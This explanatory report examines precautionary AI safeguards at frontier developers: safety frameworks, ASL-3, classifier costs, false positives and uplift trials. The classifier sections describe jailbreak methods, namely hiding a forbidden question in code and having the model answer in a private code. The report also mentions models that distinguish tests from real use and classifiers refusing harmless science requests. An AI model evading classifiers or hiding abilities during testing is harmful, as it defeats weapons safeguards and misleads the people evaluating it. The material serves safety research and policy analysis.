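# Precautionary AI safeguards whose need is unproved: what they cost and why they get relaxed

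## What precautionary safeguards are and what it means to roll them back

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, which makes Claude, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. Their models write software, answer hard scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some of these abilities could also be misused. For example, a model that helps a microbiologist plan an experiment might also help someone make a weapon. Developers therefore add safeguards, such as filters on dangerous requests and tight security for the files that hold the model.

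Developers often add a protection before anyone has shown that a danger is real, because they cannot rule the danger out. Such protections are precautionary. They impose burdens every day, while their benefit remains a matter of judgement. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether these protections can last, and about what happens when they are burdensome.

### Safety frameworks and if-then promises

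Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that matches protections to levels of model capability. METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), that September, and in May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that existed by December 2025. All twelve describe measures against misuse of a model, and eleven describe security against its theft. Nine define capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protections. Eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

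The central promise is that if a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer will have certain protections in place or wait until they are ready. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, describes a hypothetical model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer would offer the model only in settings where a determined person would reliably fail to get that advice, and would store the model where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain it. A developer that could not do both would neither release nor keep the model. These restrictions would not apply to a model without the dangerous ability.

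The promise appealed partly because people who disagreed about the danger could all sign it. Those who thought dangerous models would arrive within a year could expect strong protections by then, while those who thought the danger was remote could expect to pay for little more than regular testing.

Most tests of dangerous ability are easier than the real task. For example, a developer can quiz a model on virology far more cheaply than it can watch a novice use the model in a laboratory. A low score on an easy test is decent evidence that a model is harmless, but a high score is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous. For this reason, the Carnegie Endowment primer describes a buffer, with protections starting when a model seems near the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes a similar buffer in the company's own rules. Anthropic had to adopt the stronger protections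 if a model reached a threshold, and also if it had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Precautionary protections are therefore a normal result of such rules, and a developer's own policy can require them even when it has found no danger.

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and laws now refer to them. California requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar provisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Californian developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The companies still write most of the content and can rewrite it. Anthropic had issued nine versions of the RSP by July 2026. OpenAI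 (2026) published a separate document to show how it meets its legal duties, while its older Preparedness Framework still covers practices that go beyond the law.

### Two families of protection

The protections in these frameworks either limit what users can get out of a model or stop anyone from stealing it.

To prevent misuse, developers first train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards, so developers also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those they classify as dangerous. Developers also monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and some run trusted access programmes, in which vetted users get a version of the model with fewer restrictions.

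AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's set of stronger protections. Anthropic says the half that addresses misuse is meant to prevent extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the kind that takes a person through many steps of the work. The company did not design it to hide single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Even a narrow classifier sometimes blocks a harmless request, an error called a false positive, and the person blocked may be a scientist with a legitimate question.

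Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines. For ASL-3, Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only software from an approved list. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, stealing them would be slow, and the unusual traffic would give security staff a chance to notice and block the theft.

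The first family of safeguards depends on the second. A thief with the weights can strip out the refusal training and run the model without a classifier, so these safeguards work only on copies of the model that the developer controls. The first family is also more visible to customers, who notice at once when a question is blocked, while nobody outside the company notices that an engineer needed a colleague's approval to open a file.

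### Precaution and proof

The Carnegie Endowment primer describes an ideal experiment that could show that a protection is needed. Researchers would ask reasonably talented people without relevant expertise to make a particular weapon. One group would have the AI model, a search engine and textbooks, and a control group would have everything except the model. The difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift, the ability it adds to what people could do with other tools. No one can run this experiment, because it ends with people making weapons, but researchers can approximate it with harmless stand-ins. A large uplift in a good approximation would show the need for protection.

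Developers adopt precautionary protections without such a result. When Anthropic switched on ASL-3 for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the standard and had not determined whether the model required it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

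In the summer of 2026, OpenAI adopted some safeguards in response to an incident and others as a precaution. After an AI system exploited Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, OpenAI paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. Then, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached its framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking. A model crosses that threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI had preliminary evaluations and expert opinion but no demonstration that Astra could do this. It still tightened security and paused work on Astra that did not meet the new standard.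 The two responses overlapped in practice, since better isolation of research systems protects against both the known failure and the suspected ability.

Such decisions arise when tests can no longer show that a model's risk is low but do not show that it is high. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the announcement of a major rewrite of the company's framework, calls this condition a "zone of ambiguity". A model in this zone may be dangerous or harmless, so a protection whose need is unproved may turn out to have been vital or pointless.

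### Three ways to loosen a protection

Developers often change their protections, and much of the evidence later in this report concerns changes that made a model less restricted. There are three kinds of such changes, and an ordinary example shows how they differ.

Suppose an engineer suspects that the piers of a town's old bridge are cracked but cannot inspect them until summer, so the council bans all lorries. Drivers have to take a long detour, and hauliers complain about the fuel and point out that the next town allows lorries on a bridge of the same age. The council gives way and lifts the ban on weekdays, although nobody has inspected the piers. This is a *rollback* because the council has reduced protection against the harm it was worried about in response to the burden of that protection.

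Suppose the council buys a vehicle scale instead. Empty lorries, which the original ban stopped even though they were no threat to the bridge, may now cross, while heavy ones still have to turn round. This is a *refinement*, a change that cuts false positives and keeps the protection against the targeted harm.

Or suppose the council keeps the sign up until summer, when the engineer inspects the piers, tests the bridge under load and finds it sound. The council then takes the sign down. This is *evidence-based removal*, in which protection ends because tests have shown that the town does not need it.

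When an AI model answers a question in autumn that a classifier blocked in spring, the user cannot tell whether the developer built a better classifier, learned that the danger was not real, or wanted to stop losing customers. Stelling and colleagues found the same difficulty in companies' written frameworks. They argue that outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening when a company publishes neither a log of its changes nor the reasons for them.

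Only rollbacks support the claim that precautions get removed because they are burdensome, so they need to be distinguished from refinements and evidence-based removals. Counting every loosened filter as a rollback would make support for the claim appear everywhere, while accepting every company's account of a refinement might leave none. An if-then system should remove safeguards when evidence shows that a worry was unfounded. Anthropic allowed for this from the start with ASL-3, writing that it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. It also said that the measures would need refinement because they might occasionally block legitimate requests.

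It is sometimes hard to tell whether a change refines a safeguard or rolls it back. For example, a developer may deliberately set a classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Narrowing that margin reduces false positives, but it may also let a few more dangerous requests through. Whether the change is a refinement or a rollback then depends on how many real attacks the classifier stopped before and after, which can't be determined from a drop in complaints.

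Written promises should be considered separately from working protections, because a company can withdraw one and keep the other. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it dropped its implied commitment to pause on its own if it could not keep risks low. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect that July, still commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections.

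### The argument against costly precautions

The argument examined here draws on one Karnofsky made in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He worked at Anthropic by then and had led the rewrite of its framework, but he wrote in a personal capacity and mostly about rigid commitments in written policies. He argued that companies should seek "the most risk reduction we can get per unit of business pain". The reasoning has four steps when applied to a working protection.

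1. Nobody can show that the protection is needed. The model sits in the zone of ambiguity, which Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", and he expects models to stay there for a long time.
2. The protection is costly. It uses computing power and staff time, and it may block legitimate work. The monitoring that OpenAI extended in August 2026, to take one figure from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), adds roughly 20% to the computing that it watches over.
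3. Rivals do without it. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat another developer's slowdown as an opportunity. Anthropic warns that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Both have in mind a developer that slows or stops its work, but a milder version applies to one whose product refuses questions that a competitor's product answers.
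4. Pressure therefore builds to remove the protection. Those who bear the cost can point to no demonstrated benefit, and they can point to competitors who manage without. Karnofsky adds that the backlash may spread, so that people come to dislike safety policies in general.

The opposing view is that AI models improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so waiting for conclusive proof can leave society vulnerable to serious harm, as Bengio and colleagues told policymakers. Some of that harm could be irreversible, and a developer would then have no chance to learn from accidents as Stelling and colleagues say older high-risk industries did.

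## Why developers cannot show that a protection is needed

The argument against burdensome precautions begins with the claim that nobody can show they are needed. This is mostly true for the strongest models of 2025 and 2026, for two reasons. The tests a developer can run before launch stop being informative once a model passes them. After launch, a protection that works prevents the incidents that would have proved the danger was real.

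### What a passed test leaves open

Hacking is the clearest example. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. The company had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each required three skills: finding flaws that an attacker can exploit, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI had a test for each skill. A model that failed any test lacked a skill that every severe attack had needed, so OpenAI could place it below "High", the level at which its framework calls for extra safeguards. Every earlier model had failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three.

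OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, explains why that result did not settle the matter. One test consists of hacking puzzles with attack paths scripted in advance. Another covers only flaws in web applications. The third uses a simulated company network that nobody defends and that has little of the clutter of a real one, so the best route through it is easier to find. A model could do well on all three and still fail against a well-guarded target. OpenAI therefore called excellent results "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. It still treated the model as High, for the first time in cybersecurity, because it could no longer rule that level out. The previous model had fallen short on consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored only slightly higher on that test, 90% against 87%.

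In biology, the quick tests stopped being useful sooner. By July 2025, every model that OpenAI tried on a set of virology troubleshooting questions beat the average human score, including GPT-4o, from 2024. A test that such an old model passes can't help determine whether a new one is dangerous. Anthropic had hoped that its capability thresholds would produce agreement about risk, since a company that saw a model cross one could take the evidence to governments and competitors. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Models clearly approached them, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had crossed them, so it had a weak case for asking anyone else to act.

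A low score on a quick test rules out a dangerous ability only when the model is clearly weak and the testers have good reason to think it performed as well as it could. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompting or tools might draw out more. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

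### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic was in this position in May 2025. The threshold concerned models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had released its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the older, lighter protections because it was far enough below the threshold. But Sonnet 3.7 had improved on some tasks that stand in for work on biological weapons, and Anthropic expected a model to approach or cross the threshold soon. After that release, the company decided to put its next top model under ASL-3 whether or not it had established a need by then.

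Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for activating the protections before establishing that Opus 4 needed them. The company wanted to be ready to apply them before they became necessary, and it expected the first version to need a lot of correction, so it wanted to start early. Neither reason depends on Opus 4 being dangerous. If the model had turned out harmless, Anthropic would still have had working protections and some practice in running them. Arguments against burdensome precautions tend to leave out this benefit.

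The test results suggested danger but did not establish it. Opus 4 clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the stand-in tasks, including tasks about acquiring a virus, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4 improved only modestly and did not come near the threshold. Anthropic determined that Opus 4 did not need ASL-4, the next level up, but was still studying whether it needed ASL-3. The company said that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to a threshold.

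Anthropic had kept the option of returning to the older protections, but to use it the company would have had to show that Opus 4 was below the threshold. That would have been hard to do with the same weak tests that could not prove the danger.

### OpenAI's precautionary activations

OpenAI reached a similar decision two months later, in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and work through long research tasks. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who thought releasing the system without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

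OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows that the evidence was mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. It got all fifteen hard virology questions wrong, no better than o3. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that had no refusal training. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience. But it gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced person back by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

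OpenAI acted because its earlier models had already been on the edge of the High threshold and each new one was only slightly better. Small improvements can add up to crossing the threshold without a large jump in any single release, so a company that waits for one dramatic result may never see it. This is a good reason for precaution, but it also means the developer can't point to a particular finding when a customer asks why the restrictions exist.

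OpenAI soon treated more of its products the same way. It described its GPT-5 reasoning model in nearly identical words in August 2025, and in 2026 it applied the High safeguards for both biology and cybersecurity to GPT-5.5 Instant, the first model in its Instant series to get them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Watching people do real laboratory work would give better evidence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public attempt in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them access to an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 to a group that could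 also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The models included Claude Opus 4, so the trial came close to testing the ability that Anthropic had been unable to measure a month earlier.

The participants worked with a harmless virus on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no training or instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus.

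Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The secondary results instead favored the AI group, though mostly not by enough to rule out chance. In the AI group, 68.8% grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps into which the researchers divided the work. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (somewhat less likely) to 2.62 times (much more likely). The transcripts suggest that the help was limited because the models often produced wrong DNA sequences, although they gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube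 as more useful than any single model.

The headline result does not prove that the models were safe. The researchers had planned for success rates of roughly 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had little power. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. The trial also left out the work of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The result does make an enormous effect unlikely, at least for novices using the models of that summer. But the effect could have been anywhere from zero to large enough to worry about, and experts have not agreed on how much help to a novice would be worrying.

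Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks, and the paper appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the trial began and thirteen days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic, which supported the trial, called the results ambiguous and complained that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The delay weakens evidence that a protection is unnecessary more than evidence that it is needed. If a trial had shown that Opus 4 gave novices a great deal of help, the finding would apply to its stronger successors as well, but a finding that it gave little help is almost no evidence about a model released a year later. So far, these trials have not established either that a protection is needed or that it isn't.

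### Did Mythos Preview's hacking ability justify restricting it?

Hacking should be easier to study than biology because the experiments can be run on a computer. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software before others had similar tools. The company said the model was a leap forward in both finding software flaws and exploiting them. Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. In June the independent research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which gathered the public evidence on both skills.

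The evidence on exploiting flaws favoured Anthropic. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the same trend. Some sceptics had thought the two models equal, which Epoch AI attributed partly to comparisons with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found a step up over earlier models, in a field that was already improving fast, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

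The evidence on finding flaws was harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, software that had already been heavily inspected and scanned with other AI tools, tried Mythos Preview, which found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model and its predecessors were all very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

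These measurements are about as good as a developer will get, but they don't show that the restriction was needed. Epoch AI expected that if abilities like Mythos Preview's became widely available, everyone would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. That forecast is reasonable and is based on a well-measured ability. Whether attackers would have done serious damage with the model in April depends on who would have used it and how quickly defenders would have reacted, and no benchmark measures either.

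### The biology assessment by autumn 2026

Anthropic now assesses two levels of chemical and biological weapons capability. A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons. It was unclear whether Opus 4 had reached a similar threshold. A model has "CB-2" capabilities if it can stand in for the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

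Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, covers one model in two versions. Fable is open to everyone and blocks risky work in biology and hacking, while Mythos is limited to vetted users and blocks less. In the card's summary, Anthropic judges that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The detailed section is more guarded. There Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes this threshold and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having done so. The model scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology, where human experts average 0.22, and it exceeded Anthropic's mark for notable ability on both of its long virology tasks. But on a task about designing DNA that gets past the checks of companies that make it to order, the model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, and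 Anthropic doubts that this test is much of a guide to real biology. Sixteen months after the Opus 4 decision, and with a much stronger model, Anthropic still described the result as one that "may" cross the threshold.

Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Some of the evidence was less reassuring. Of three chemistry experts who rated the model's help, two judged it comparable to help from a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero out of four. In another exercise, teams with AI support designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the teams that included specialists in plant disease from those without, which suggests that the model made up for much of the missing expertise.

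Anthropic had already found the question hard in June, when it judged that Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated definition of the CB-2 threshold among the recent changes to the company's framework. Anthropic put wider biology restrictions on Mythos 5 and kept them for Mythos 5.1, although it had concluded that each model was below the threshold.

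The next model, in November, brought another modest rise, and Anthropic again decided that CB-2 was out of reach. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agreed but asked what score would have led to the opposite decision. He pointed to an exercise in which graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to match the submitted plans, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. Nobody had announced in advance what number would be too high, and Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of testing will reveal a sudden jump before it happens. Fable 5.2 still launched with strong biology safeguards, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites biomedical researchers to apply for the less restricted version.

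Once a protection is in place, the developer also has less reason to find out whether it is needed, even though the developer is best placed to do so. Anthropic acknowledges in the September card that when its safeguards already keep a risk low, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed the threshold. This is a sensible use of staff time, since the answer would not change what the company does in the short term.

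### What a quiet year can tell anyone

If a developer switches on a protection and a year passes without an incident, critics will say the danger was imaginary and defenders will say the protection worked. Simple arithmetic shows how strongly the year without incidents supports each claim.

Suppose a developer starts out thinking a danger is as likely to be real as not. If it is real, the chance of a serious incident in a year is 50% without the protection and 5% with it. If it is not real, there is never an incident. Among 1,000 developers in this position who all use the protection, 500 face a real danger, and 25 of those have an incident during the year. The other 475 have no incident, and neither do the 500 who face no danger. The danger is therefore real for 475 of the 975 developers who have no incident. So a developer that has gone a year without an incident should put the chance that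 the danger is real at about 49%, barely below the 50% it started with.

Someone who forgets about the protection will expect half of the 500 developers in real danger to have had an incident by now. That would leave 250 of them without an incident, along with the 500 who are not in danger, so this observer will conclude that the chance that the danger is real has dropped to 250 out of 750, or 33%. The mistake grows with time. After five years without an incident, if nothing else changes, the right figure is still about 44%, but the observer has reached 3% and regards the protection as an obvious waste.

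In this example, a developer who starts at 50% can justify moving to 33% only by going a year without the protection and having no incident. That year carries a 25% chance of a serious incident, compared with 2.5% if the protection stays on. If the incident could be a catastrophe, few people would accept that risk to find out whether the protection is needed.

The critics can fairly reply that the calculation assumes the protection works. If it does nothing, the chance of an incident in a dangerous year stays at 50% and the forgetful observer's 33% is correct. A developer who thinks it equally likely that the protection works as described and that it does nothing should end the quiet year at 42%. People who disagree about what a quiet year means may therefore actually disagree about how easily attackers can get around the protection. That question is much easier to test, because a developer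 can pay people to attack the protection.

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (May 20, 2026) reported that early fears about Mythos Preview looked overstated a month after its release, and that some people in cybersecurity thought the wider reaction overblown. But Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations, so a calm month was to be expected whether the model was harmless or was dangerous but used carefully. Sceptics had a better argument in GPT-5.5, whose launch had not led to a catastrophe either, but Epoch AI judged GPT-5.5 much worse at exploiting flaws than the Mythos Preview that partners received. The curl maintainers' experience is stronger evidence for the sceptics than any period without a catastrophe, because it bears on what the model can do, which the restriction on access did not hide.

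Developers can still collect some evidence of danger while a protection is working. Anthropic reviews past conversations with slower, more accurate monitors, watches criminal forums for jailbreaks and pays outsiders who find them. Repeated, skilled attempts to get weapons advice would be a reason to raise one's estimate of the danger. They would show that somebody wanted the advice, but not that this person could have used it to build anything. To learn that, researchers have to switch the safeguards off in a controlled setting, as Hong and colleagues did. The results take months, and the models tested will be out of date by then.

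## What the protections cost in computing, blocked work and staff time

Developers struggle to measure the danger that a protection guards against, but they can measure how much computing a classifier uses and how many requests it blocks. Anthropic has published both figures for several versions of its classifiers. Figures for staff time and slower engineering are scarcer, so the evidence on those is mostly the judgement of people who work at the companies.

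### How a classifier checks a conversation

Anthropic's classifiers begin as a list of rules in plain English, which the company calls a constitution. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals but allow questions about soap-making or high-school chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers turn such rules into a filter. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers, some forbidden and some allowed. The researchers vary these examples by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks, then train classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. If a new danger comes up, they can edit the rules and train again.

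The system has an input classifier, which checks the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average, the output classifier estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore start reading at once, without waiting for a check of the whole answer, but an answer may stop partway through. Lowering the limit blocks more attacks but also more harmless answers, such as help with homework.

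Sharma and colleagues offered outsiders up to $15,000 to break their first prototype, and about 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more making serious attempts. Nobody found a single method that got answers to all ten test questions about weapons in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat site, which is far too much for a commercial product.

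The team then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. They based the classifiers on a smaller model, wrote a much longer list of harmless topics and reset the thresholds for blocking. In a large set of automated attacks, 86% succeeded without the classifiers and less than 5% succeeded with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The refusal figure is rough because it reflects only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

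The burden also depends on how much the rules cover. When the team used the same improved methods with rules for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the system wrongly refused about 1.74% of real traffic. With more forbidden topics, more harmless questions probably fall close to one. Anthropic kept the scope narrow when it switched on ASL-3 in May 2025, and its launch report describes classifiers that at first covered only biological weapons. The company called the extra computing "moderate" and gave no figure.

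Most of that computing goes to processing input. In the traffic that Sharma and colleagues sampled to estimate costs, an average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. When a user pastes in a long contract, checking it takes a lot of computing, even though it has nothing to do with weapons.

### Why the computing cost fell

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the older system. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a forbidden question through a block of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in a private code, for example by calling dangerous ingredients "food flavorings", so that the answer looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This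 initial version of the new system resisted attacks better but used 50% more computing than the old one.

They then reduced the computing needed by checking most conversations less thoroughly. A small classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one, which made the decision. The small classifier could flag conversations readily, because a false alarm led only to a second check that the user never noticed. Together with newer underlying models and more efficient software, this cut the computing needed by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

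The largest saving in computation came from replacing the small classifier with a linear probe. As a language model writes, it produces lists of numbers that represent the text. A probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, and researchers choose the weights so that the sum rises when the content is harmful. Because the model has already produced the numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a Google model family, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion. In the final system, the probe checks every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

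Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Refusals per 10,000 real requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 7.3 |
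| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 3.6 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 5.0 |

The older system used almost 30 times as much extra computing as the new one. If the older system added about 24% to the computing needed to run a model, as the 2025 version did, the new one adds less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two teams tested different classifiers on different models.

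There is less evidence that the protection also became stronger. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the older system's rate they would have found about four, so luck could explain the difference. Expert attackers outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. Still, nothing in these results suggests that protection weakened as its overhead fell, so the change looks like a refinement rather than a rollback.

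Refusals fell much less than computing did. In the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older system refused 0.073% of real traffic and the new one 0.05%, a like-for-like drop of about a third. They also contrast the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look more than sevenfold. Replacing the small classifier with the probe raised refusals from 3.6 to 5.0 per 10,000, and in separate tests the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the ordinary classifiers did. The protection now requires almost no extra computing from Anthropic, but the switch to the probe may have made it slightly worse for scientists.

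OpenAI limits computing in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues describe a fast classifier that picks out conversations about sensitive subjects such as biology, and a second, more compute-intensive one that examines only those. Newer protections can still use a lot of computing. OpenAI's extended internal monitoring adds roughly 20%, nearly as much as Anthropic's classifiers did in early 2025. That figure may fall too, but nobody can count on that when deciding whether to turn the monitoring on.

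### What a small error rate means for biologists

Harmful requests are so rare that even a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% would block mostly harmless ones. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests a day and 10 of them are harmful. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.5% would block about 50,000 harmless requests a day, and one with a rate of 0.05% would block about 5,000. Even if the better classifier caught all 10 harmful requests, only about one in 500 of the requests it blocked would be harmful. For half of the blocked requests to be harmful, the false positive rate would have to fall to one in a million.

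The 5,000 mistakes are also spread unevenly across users. Somebody who wants a recipe or a cover letter will probably never see one. Suppose 1% of requests, or 100,000 a day, are about biology, and all the mistakes fall on them. The classifier then blocks one biology question in 20, so a researcher who asks 20 a day loses about one. At the higher error rate, it would block half. A developer can therefore report a low average error rate while some of its most expert customers find the product unreliable, and some of them may move to a rival.

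Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in false positives was more noticeable for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when Claude Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" in June 2026, the system switched to a less capable model. The same question soon got a normal answer. One anecdote can't show how often such errors happened, but it does show why a user might doubt that the filter was aimed at weapons.

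Cybersecurity requests are probably harder to filter than biology requests. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but companies testing their own defences need many of the techniques that attackers use. A classifier that checks only the request may be unable to distinguish the two groups, in which case the developer has to find out who is asking.

An organisation can ask Anthropic to exempt its staff from certain classifier blocks. To qualify, it needs an existing relationship with Anthropic, proof that it is legitimate, basic security and a record of following the usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor exempted users and can switch the blocks back on. Exemptions spare a large research institute much of the disruption, but an independent researcher with no such relationship still faces the false positives. Anthropic's staff also have to decide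 each case.

### How security controls change daily work

Protecting a model's weights takes time from the developer's own engineers. Under Anthropic's two-person rule, an employee who wants access must log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's approval on the spot. The permission expires automatically. These steps make an intruder who takes over one employee's account less likely to reach the weights. They also mean a short wait for one person and an interruption for another each time someone has a legitimate reason to use the weights.

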